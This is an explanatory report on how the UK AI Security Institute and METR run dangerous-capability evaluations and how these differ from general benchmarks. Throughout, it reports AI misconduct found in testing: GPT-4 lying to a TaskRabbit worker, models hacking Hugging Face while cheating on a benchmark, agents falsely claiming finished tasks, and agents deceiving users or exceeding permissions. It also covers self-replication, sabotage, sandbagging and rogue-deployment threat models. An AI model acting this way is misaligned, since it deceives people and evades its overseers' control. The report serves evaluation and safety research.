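# Dangerous-capability evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute and METR, and how they differ from general benchmarks

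## What are dangerous-capability evaluations, and who are AISI and METR?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that a stated threat model links to severe harm. A threat model describes who or what causes the harm, the steps involved, and the AI abilities those steps require. For example, a tester worried about attacks on power grids might list the stages of such an attack, pick the stages where a model's help would matter most, and build a test for each. Developers and governments can use the results when deciding whether to release a model and how to protect it against misuse.

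AI companies run these tests on their own models, but two outside organizations have done much to shape how they are done. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK government. METR, pronounced "meter" and short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

### Basic terms

Most of the models these bodies test are large language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing and computer code, then train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse some requests. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies charge by the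 token, and testers often state how much effort they allowed a model as a number of tokens.

On its own, a language model only produces text. To let it act, engineers put it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. A model that can use tools in such a loop to take many steps towards a goal is called an agent, and the software around the model is called the scaffold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the AI Security Institute's first year, describes scaffolding as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. Testers care about the scaffold because a model that fails a task with a poor scaffold may pass it with a better one.

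A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People use general benchmarks mainly to compare models or track progress in general ability. A typical one might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems, with a mark for each right answer. Developers often publish these scores in their launch announcements. Safety test results usually appear instead in the system card, a document that the developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its abilities, its risks, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Some system cards also summarise what outside testers found.

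### A simple example

AISI makes extensive use of "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from computer-security competitions. The testers set up a computer system and hide a flag in it, usually an unguessable string of characters. For example, the flag might be in a file on a web server whose login page mistakenly puts whatever a visitor types into the name box straight into a database command. The agent receives the server's address, the goal, and a scaffold through which it can send requests and run programs. It tries some inputs on the login page, and a stray quotation mark produces a database error that reveals the mistake. The agent then writes an input that makes the database return the administrator's password, logs in, opens the file and submits the flag. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one and records a pass. If the agent gets stuck at the error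 message or runs out of tokens first, the program records a failure.

The exercise harms nobody, since the testers own the server and it holds nothing of value. The threat model behind it is that an intruder who wants to steal a company's data, but lacks the skill to find and exploit a flaw, might get that skill from an AI model. A pass shows that the agent can do that one step against a target built to be breakable. Real attacks have more steps, and real networks often have people defending them, so one pass is weak evidence that a model could carry out a whole attack.

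Failures are also hard to interpret. A model that fails a task might have passed with a better scaffold or a larger token budget. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about its ability in the others. Testers therefore use many tasks at different levels of difficulty and work to get the model's best performance.

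### Where the practice came from

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to ARC Evals, a team at the Californian nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team wanted to know whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. A model that could earn money, rent servers and start new copies of itself might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down, and in early 2023 nobody had checked whether a leading model was close to being able to do this.

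The testers put GPT-4 in a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They asked whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. They also tested it on parts of the problem, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person (a fraudulent message meant to extract a password), installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people for small jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for casual work.

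In a famous episode from the TaskRabbit tests, GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Because a researcher was helping the model use the website, the episode was better evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly than that it could operate without help.

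OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) that the versions ARC Evals tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. The finding had two large gaps, which OpenAI acknowledged. The testers could not give the model extra training for the task, and they never had the final version that was released to the public. The result is too old to be a guide to agents in 2026, but the method is still more relevant than the result. The team began with a route to harm, worked out what a model would need to be able to do along that route, and gave the model tools before testing it.

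Two months later, Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out a general framework for this sort of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and research institutes. They defined "extreme" risks as those involving harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order. Their main distinction was between dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations, which test its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the ability.

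Because they separated capability from propensity, Shevlane and colleagues could propose, as a cautious rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own goals are bad. Under this rule, a model with such abilities counts as dangerous even if it behaves well. The group listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyber-offence and self-proliferation, and wanted the results of evaluations to inform decisions about training, release and security, as well as what companies tell outsiders. They also accepted that evaluations would miss some dangers, such as harms that depend on how society uses a model or threats that nobody has thought of. The framework, like the GPT-4 exercise, is now part of the field's history, but its distinction between capability and propensity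 is still in everyday use.

### METR

ARC Evals separated from its parent organisation in December 2023 and took the name METR. METR now says its purpose is to study the most advanced agents to understand whether their developers are "on track to lose control of them". The fear is that AI systems broadly more capable than people could come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, perhaps too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious.

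For most of its history, METR has measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied propensity (whether agents might take actions that no human intended) and safeguards (whether people could detect and contain those actions). Recent work featured on its home page includes an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and an investigation of how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

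Donations fund nearly all of METR's work. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, provided its first institutional-scale funding, and later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. AISI is also a donor, and METR describes the two as partners, so they are not fully independent sources of evidence. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, on assessing loss-of-control risks.

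METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use what it calls significant free tokens from AI companies, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. This in-kind support is probably worth a good deal to an organisation that runs agents on long tasks. METR is small, and names 25 technical and seven operations staff besides its leadership and policy staff.

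### The AI Security Institute

AISI began as a taskforce created by the British government in 2023 and chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said that advanced AI could bring new medicines and abundant clean energy, but warned that it could also concentrate unaccountable power, erode public safety or threaten international security.

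Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's present name, which kept the same initials, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

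AISI used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the prime minister broke up in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister. AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It measures those risks and develops and tests ways of reducing them.

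AISI has far more money and people than METR. The AI Security Institute's *About* page, which predates the move, gives a budget of £66 million per financial year, along with priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million as part of a package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The increase in the yearly budget depends on how many years that money has to cover.

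AISI has about 200 staff, and its director and chief research officer lead it as equals, according to a recruitment notice for the director on Jobsgopublic. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that more than a hundred of the staff are technical experts. Six months earlier, he told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that AISI had tested over 30 models.

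### Legal standing and access

Once a model is on sale, AISI and METR can use it much as any customer can. But they largely depend on the company's consent to test a model before release, to test a version without its trained refusals, or to see reasoning that the company hides from customers. METR is a private nonprofit with no official powers. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and these companies have provided it with access and tokens.

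AISI is part of the government, but it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece that broadly admires the institute, describe it as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers and argue that its access has come under threat. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI regulation.

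Ministers have given different signals about whether to close that gap. Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used a BBC interview in early December to reject calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas.

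## How do they differ from general benchmarks?

Dangerous-capability evaluations resemble general benchmarks in form, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats both as standardised tests of how well an AI system does on specific tasks. They differ in how testers choose and run the tasks and in what they conclude from the score.

In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes what usually happens to a benchmark. Researchers publish tasks that current models do badly on, developers improve their models, and eventually the best models get nearly everything right. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the leading models. GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions that Rein worked on, was close to saturation by the time of the interview.

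### Starting from a harm

Unlike GPQA, which starts from a subject and a level of difficulty, a dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, and this changes which skills are worth testing.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from cybersecurity. An official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system worries that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official is mainly concerned about insiders, developers who already work for the organisation that runs the infrastructure. Insiders can program and they know the network, so there is little point in testing whether the AI can write ordinary code or research the target from outside. Insiders lack the skill to move from one machine to more important ones while still running malicious code. The testers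 therefore measure that skill, and they might set the threshold at doing it with a good chance of evading standard security software.

A general cybersecurity benchmark would probably include outside research and basic programming, because they are part of the subject. Its average score would combine results on those skills with results on the one skill that matters to this official.

Threat models only partly determine which tasks METR uses. Rein says METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because its threat models depend on them, and partly because a program can easily check the answers. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR acknowledges that its tasks measure something closer to general professional skill in engineering and research, and says it would like to tie them more closely to the steps of concrete threat models.

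### Could it happen at all?

A company choosing a model for its staff can use general benchmarks to see which one is better on average. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead tests whether a model is near or past a level of ability that would enable severe harm, according to the definition in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Ranking models and judging whether one is dangerous can depend on different results from the same test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, describes how Anthropic's model performed on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A leaderboard would show a lead of six steps. But Mythos Preview also completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts,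 which no model had done before. AISI concluded from this that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access.

Testers put more work into elicitation because they want to know what is possible. A fair ranking requires similar conditions for every model, while a danger test needs the conditions in which a model does best, since an attacker would look for those too. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 before releasing it in early 2026, and for each dangerous-capability test it reported the highest score from any version. This makes the result more cautious, though it would be cheating on a leaderboard.

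Dangerous-capability evaluations can also compare models with human experts instead of with each other. Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.7% on a set of virology questions with images, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. This was well below Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so Sonnet would look unimpressive in a ranking. But Anthropic's threshold was the human expert average of 22.1%, which all three models exceeded, and their order made little difference to the safety assessment.

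Human scores do not always show what model score should cause concern. On another SecureBio test, about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, people with biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.3% on the test. Anthropic still found the threshold for concern unclear because it could not say how the questions related to building a weapon.

### Refusals, secrecy and the cost of mistakes

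If a model refuses every question about growing a virus, someone comparing products could reasonably score it zero, since customers will get no answers. That score is almost useless for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the model may know all the answers, and someone who stole its weights could train the refusals away. METR (2024) classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, along with software bugs. The tester can remove the cause and run the task again, or count the run as a success. For the same reason, the AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the usual training to refuse, as well as the version they intend to release.

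Outside researchers can usually download a general benchmark, run it themselves and look for mistakes. They cannot do this with much of AISI's work, and AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the work is too sensitive to publish all the methods. One reason for secrecy, which also applies to general benchmarks, is that a model may have memorised answers that are online or may look them up. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam, a general benchmark of very hard questions, it blocked a list of websites where the model might find the answers. The other reason is specific to dangerous subjects. A realistic question about making a pathogen, together with its marking scheme, could teach somebody how to make one.

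Keeping tasks secret means that outsiders have to take the results largely on trust. It also offers less protection than it seems to against a company that wants a low score. METR (2024) argued in an example protocol for testing autonomous AI that such a company does not need to see the tasks, because its model will do badly on long tasks if the company puts little effort into elicitation. METR kept some of its tasks private but did not consider a large stock of secret tasks an especially high priority.

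A mistake in a general benchmark might lead a customer to buy the second-best model. Gekker and colleagues point out that in a dangerous-capability evaluation, mistakes in either direction are harmful. If testers miss a dangerous ability, a company may release a model that it should have held back. If the test is too strict, the company may restrict a harmless model, and people may have stopped trusting the test by the time a real danger appears.

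METR's protocol puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. To say with 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, a tester needs the entire confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between runs, to fall below that threshold. If the range includes the threshold, the tester must do more runs or treat the model as over it. METR also recommended very cautious thresholds. It considered the risk of false alarms acceptable because it expected the usual response to be a pause for better tests, before anyone paid for expensive protection.

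### Rare successes and zero scores

Suppose a model solves a harmful task in 5% of single attempts. On a benchmark it scores 5%, and most readers would conclude that it can't really do the task. An attacker, however, can try again. Each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

With 50 attempts it rises to 92%.

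Whether this matters depends on the harm. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. An attacker can usually tell at once whether it works, and can reuse one that does. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic recalls that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 managed to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. The average is below 1%, but two exploits are enough to show that the model could do it. (When Anthropic later made this into a formal test, it left out some of the browser's defences, so a success there falls short of breaking into a real user's computer.)

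Other harms depend on reliability. METR's 2024 tasks were mostly routine jobs that a model would have to do repeatedly to gather resources and become hard to shut down. If a plan has 24 such steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the plan works about 8% of the time (0.9^24). At 10% per step, it would practically never work. METR therefore averaged results over runs. It also objected that a rule based on a single success is very noisy, since the same model could pass one week and fail the next, and a company could repeat the test until it got the result it wanted. For a task like building a bioweapon, where one success would be enough, METR suggested giving the model perhaps ten times the budget and letting it choose between many short attempts and one long one.

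A zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the model fails in all of 30 runs. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence, set the chance of 30 straight failures to 5% and solve for the rate, p:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

A model that succeeds almost one time in ten would still fail every run in 5% of 30-run tests. Somebody who gave that model 20 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so it takes around 300 runs to rule out a rate above 1%.

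Testers can rarely run a long task 300 times. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten attempts at its 32-step attack, and the model never finished. Based on those ten failures alone, its true success rate could be as high as 26%. The number of completed steps gives information that the lack of successes doesn't. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, which suggests that it was usually a long way from the end.

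All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which can be far from true. Anthropic tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack a model that reads it, with ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 20.45% of the attempts worked. If every attempt had had that chance independently, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 90% of the scenarios, but the actual figure was 54%.

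The likely explanation is that some scenarios were easy and others were close to impossible. Likewise, a model that averages 5% over 100 different tasks might solve five of them every time and the other 95 never, in which case 20 attempts at each would still give 5%. So the 0.95^20 calculation is sound for repeated runs of one task with a known success rate, but it can greatly exaggerate the danger if the 5% is an average over a suite.

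Outside the laboratory, attempts also affect each other. An attacker can learn from a failed attempt and change the instructions, making later attempts more likely to work, but a defender who notices the first attempt may block the rest.

Scores of zero have a related problem, because 30 failures may all have the same cause. One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. With that bug, a model could fail 30 times without seeing the task, and the 9.5% limit would not measure its ability. METR wants someone to read the record of every run that scored below full marks to find out why. This takes a lot of labour for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but relying on a zero is hard to justify without it.

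### Capability, propensity and safeguards

If a model doesn't carry out an attack, it may be unable to, it may be able to but tend not to, or a filter may have stopped it. Capability tests remove as many obstacles as possible, while propensity tests give the model a choice and record what it does. Safeguard tests keep the model's protections on while testers try to get harmful help from it or hijack it.

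The July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shows why capability and propensity need separate tests. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, using at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to do this was unsurprising given earlier benchmark results and expert assessments. But it is hard to predict from a high score on a hacking test whether a model will hack a real company to improve its score.

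In Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning or extra protection fell to at least one attack in 49% of the scenarios. With Anthropic's safeguards added, the figure was about 2%. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower figure describes the whole protected system and would not apply if someone removed the safeguards.

Propensity and safeguards are harder to separate when the safeguard is a trained refusal, because the training changes what the model tends to do. AISI has asked models for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and used another model to grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. It treats a high share of substantial replies as a sign that the model is inclined to comply and that its refusal training is weak. The test does not measure capability, which here means how much the advice would help a criminal.

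If evaluators can show convincingly that a model cannot do something harmful, tests of its propensity and safeguards become less urgent. This is called the inability argument. Once the model can do it, the case for release has to rest on propensity and safeguards. Capability tests also fail to separate capability from propensity if a model is sandbagging, because its propensity to underperform lowers its score.

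### Tasks that serve both purposes

Some well-known task sets can be described as either dangerous-capability evaluations or general benchmarks. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), specialists first drew up threat models and then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need. To avoid publishing anything too dangerous, they asked about topics that lead up to the hazardous knowledge, are closely related to it or form part of it.

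WMDP therefore starts from harm, and *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous abilities, counts it as a dangerous-capability evaluation. *FUSE* also places GPQA in this line of work, as a source of expert-level questions. But Li and colleagues also designed WMDP as a benchmark for "unlearning", or removing knowledge from a trained model. For that purpose, the best method is the one that lowers the WMDP score most while leaving general ability intact.

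A low score on this test is better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Li and colleagues say that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps for making a weapon. Low scores still need careful interpretation, because guessing gets about 25% with four options, and a model that deliberately gave wrong answers would also do badly.

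*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is typical of a general benchmark in a specialist subject, although it was partly motivated by concern about misuse. It consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four public competitions, chosen to be recent and to cover a wide range of difficulty. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and almost 25 hours to solve them. Zhang and colleagues compared eight models and found that the best agents solved only tasks that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less. They published the tasks and code, noting that other researchers could not readily run AISI's and OpenAI's tests.

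Anthropic later used Cybench to assess Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. It ran 35 of the benchmark's tasks ten times each, and the model solved them every time. Anthropic decided that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. A test that every model passes can't be used to rank them, but a perfect score still has some value in a safety assessment because it shows that the model has the tested skills. It doesn't show how far the model's abilities exceed them.

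SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of a general benchmark that also serves as a dangerous-capability evaluation, because nothing in it is harmful. It consists of real bug reports from Python projects, and a model passes by writing a fix that satisfies automatic checks. Anthropic reports the overall score as a measure of general ability. For its safety policy, it also runs the model ten times on the 45 valid tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. An average above 22.5, half of those tasks, would cross a threshold for autonomous software work. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 21.7.

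Here the threat model, the threshold and the consequences turn an ordinary benchmark into a dangerous-capability evaluation, even though the tasks stay the same. But the benchmark may be a poor substitute for the work Anthropic's threshold describes. The threshold is about jobs that would take one of its junior engineers two to eight hours, while the benchmark uses tasks of just over an hour from public Python projects. The model's score was also less than one task away from the threshold, so which side of the threshold it fell on is weak evidence.

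AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses the institute's own hacking tasks to plot progress over time. To keep the results comparable, AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledged understates what the models can do. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens because it wants to know how far a model can get. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance in these attacks kept improving as the token budget grew, with no plateau.

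Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore differ from general benchmarks mostly in how they are used. Testers can take almost any set of tasks, remove a model's refusals, look for its best performance and compare the result with a threshold. But general benchmarks don't give them everything they need. SecureBio has a test in which a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. AISI has one in which an agent must secretly copy a model's weights out of a computer system while doing a legitimate job, with another model monitoring it. Nobody would have written these tasks without a particular harm in mind, although general benchmark scores might still statistically predict the results.

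## Which capabilities are tested, and why those?

AISI tests for many kinds of harm, most of which begin with a person misusing AI. METR concentrates on loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably stop them.

| Area | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A main area, with hacking tasks and simulated networks | Uses some cybersecurity tasks to measure agents' general ability, but does not assess misuse |
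| Chemistry and biology | A main area, with the riskiest tasks kept secret | Outside its risk assessments |
| Crime | Tests whether models comply with criminal requests | Outside its risk assessments |
| Human influence | Studies persuasion, deception and emotional attachment | Outside its risk assessments |
| Wider social effects | Studies overreliance on AI, unstable markets and job losses | Outside its risk assessments |
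| AI that copies itself and survives without permission | Has its own benchmark, RepliBench | A main threat model |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Has some simplified tasks | A main threat model |
| AI that sabotages its developer | Tests both ability and propensity | A main threat model, now studied mostly at the level of whole companies |

AISI does some work on each of METR's main subjects, so the biggest difference is that METR leaves misuse to others.

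### How AISI chose its list

When AISI chooses which risks to study, it considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly bad, and whether a government-backed research body is well placed to deal with it.

Cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons fit all of these criteria. Governments hold secret information about real attackers and weapons, so a body inside government can probably write more realistic threat models than an outsider. For cyberattack, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's technical authority on cyber security, to find scenarios that could cause significant harm. AISI then defines the abilities a model would need in each scenario and tries to work out how much expertise an attacker would need to get the model to use those abilities. AISI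 calls its work on chemistry and biology "dual-use science" because the same knowledge can help someone make a medicine or a weapon.

AISI works with the Home Office and law enforcement to map how criminals might use AI to harm people in Britain. It looks for help from AI that goes beyond what a criminal could already find on the internet or the dark web.

AISI's work on human influence covers attempts to persuade or deceive people, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for a person to notice. In one study, people and AI systems play a game in which a "detective" chats with another player, who may have been told to lie, and tries to work out that player's gender. AISI wants to know how well AI can manipulate people, and it considers these skills both dangerous in themselves and a critical step toward loss of control.

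AISI has said its list may change. Its work on wider social effects was new in 2025, and it was also exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### METR's three threat models

METR chose its list out of concern that AI could one day take power away from people entirely. It acknowledges that people disagree widely about how likely this is in the foreseeable future, but considers the risk serious enough to examine. The abilities needed for a takeover seemed far off in 2025, so METR looked for ones that would probably come earlier and make a takeover much more plausible.

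METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a big step towards assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control. The evaluation used three threat models.

One capability was the automation of AI research, for which METR's threshold was AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or that otherwise causes a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. The resulting models could be very dangerous if somebody stole them or the company handled them carelessly. A tenfold speed-up is a high bar because engineers cannot reach it if checking the AI's code takes more than a tenth of their original working time, even if the AI writes all the code instantly.

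Another of METR's threat models was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. The third was sabotage. A model might mislead the people testing it, or secretly damage its developer's work in a way that makes a later disaster more likely.

Sabotage is harder to assess from outside than the other two. A model could do it while staying on the developer's computers and appearing to follow orders, so the risk depends on what jobs the developer gives the model and who checks its work. When METR assessed a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it left out most forms of sabotage. METR said it was finding it harder to decide which kinds to include, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. It still considered whether the model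 might have tampered with the evidence, relying partly on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, including one that the company was not using the model for critical safety work.

METR found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of rogue replication or of dramatically accelerating AI research. It also thought that models developed in the six months after the November assessment would pose little risk of either if progress followed existing trends.

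METR continued to study sabotage by reviewing companies' own assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that a model's autonomous actions "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". In a review of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR also suspected that the model might have other worrying behaviours that nobody had detected.

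### From a threat model to a test

To turn its threat model for self-replication into a set of tasks, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. An engineer starts with an accident, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. AISI started with an AI system spreading copies of itself across the internet and worked backwards to the abilities this would require.

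UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) is the result. AISI identified four necessary abilities, then kept dividing them until each piece was small enough to test.

| What the AI must be able to do | Example of a task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model's weights | Copy weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtain money and computing power | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider | Good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but failed identity checks |
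| Install copies on new machines | Set up a working copy that can then copy itself again | Struggled to set up a robust copy from scratch |
| Keep running and avoid human control | Build a system for managing copies on many machines | Struggled to maintain lasting access |

RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 groups of related tasks. AISI ran them in an isolated environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment companies. None of the seven models it tested could do all the tasks. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than 50% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest version of each task, it reached that level in nine groups.

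Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous measure. If the attempts are independent, a model can have an even chance of passing with a success rate per attempt of only:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067, or about 7%

An AI trying to escape would need to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing, and it might not get ten attempts at each one.

The scores may also understate what the models could do. Some models identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical. Others reported finishing a task when they had done none of it. AISI also expected the identity-check results to improve substantially, because companies had released better image generators since the tests.

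AISI designed RepliBench to support inability arguments. If a model cannot do all the component tasks, it probably cannot replicate by itself, assuming AISI has correctly identified the necessary abilities. AISI does not claim that passing every task shows a model can replicate. It never tested the whole chain in a single run, so a model could pass every task and still fail to combine them.

### What later models have done

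UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the ten-attempt results above. Models were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

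Other researchers have tested larger parts of the chain at once. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) summarises experiments by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves to another machine and ran there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether agents given a single prompt could break into a test machine and set up a working copy of a model on it without further human help.

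In that experiment, the agents running on Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, rather than their own. This is weaker evidence that a model could steal itself from its developer, but it exposes a gap in the chain of four abilities, because an AI willing to run on a different model can skip the theft. It could also pay for access to a model instead of obtaining any weights, as ARC Evals assumed in its 2023 tests of GPT-4.

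By late 2026, it is therefore hard to argue that the leading models are safe on the grounds that they cannot copy a model at all. But installing one copy on a test machine is still much easier than paying for servers month after month while people try to shut the copies down.

### The Frontier Risk Report

An agent that works inside an AI company would need fewer steps to replicate itself than the agent in RepliBench. The company already has the weights and the servers, so the agent only needs to use them without permission. METR examined this possibility in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report.

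METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes its plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. Models can cause harm while a company is using them internally, before release. For the later Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models.

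The main threat in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June is a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to the report, agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

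METR based these conclusions on evidence about what agents could do, what they tended to do and whether anyone would stop them. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially when the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a large rogue deployment would probably need.

On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what their users had allowed, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

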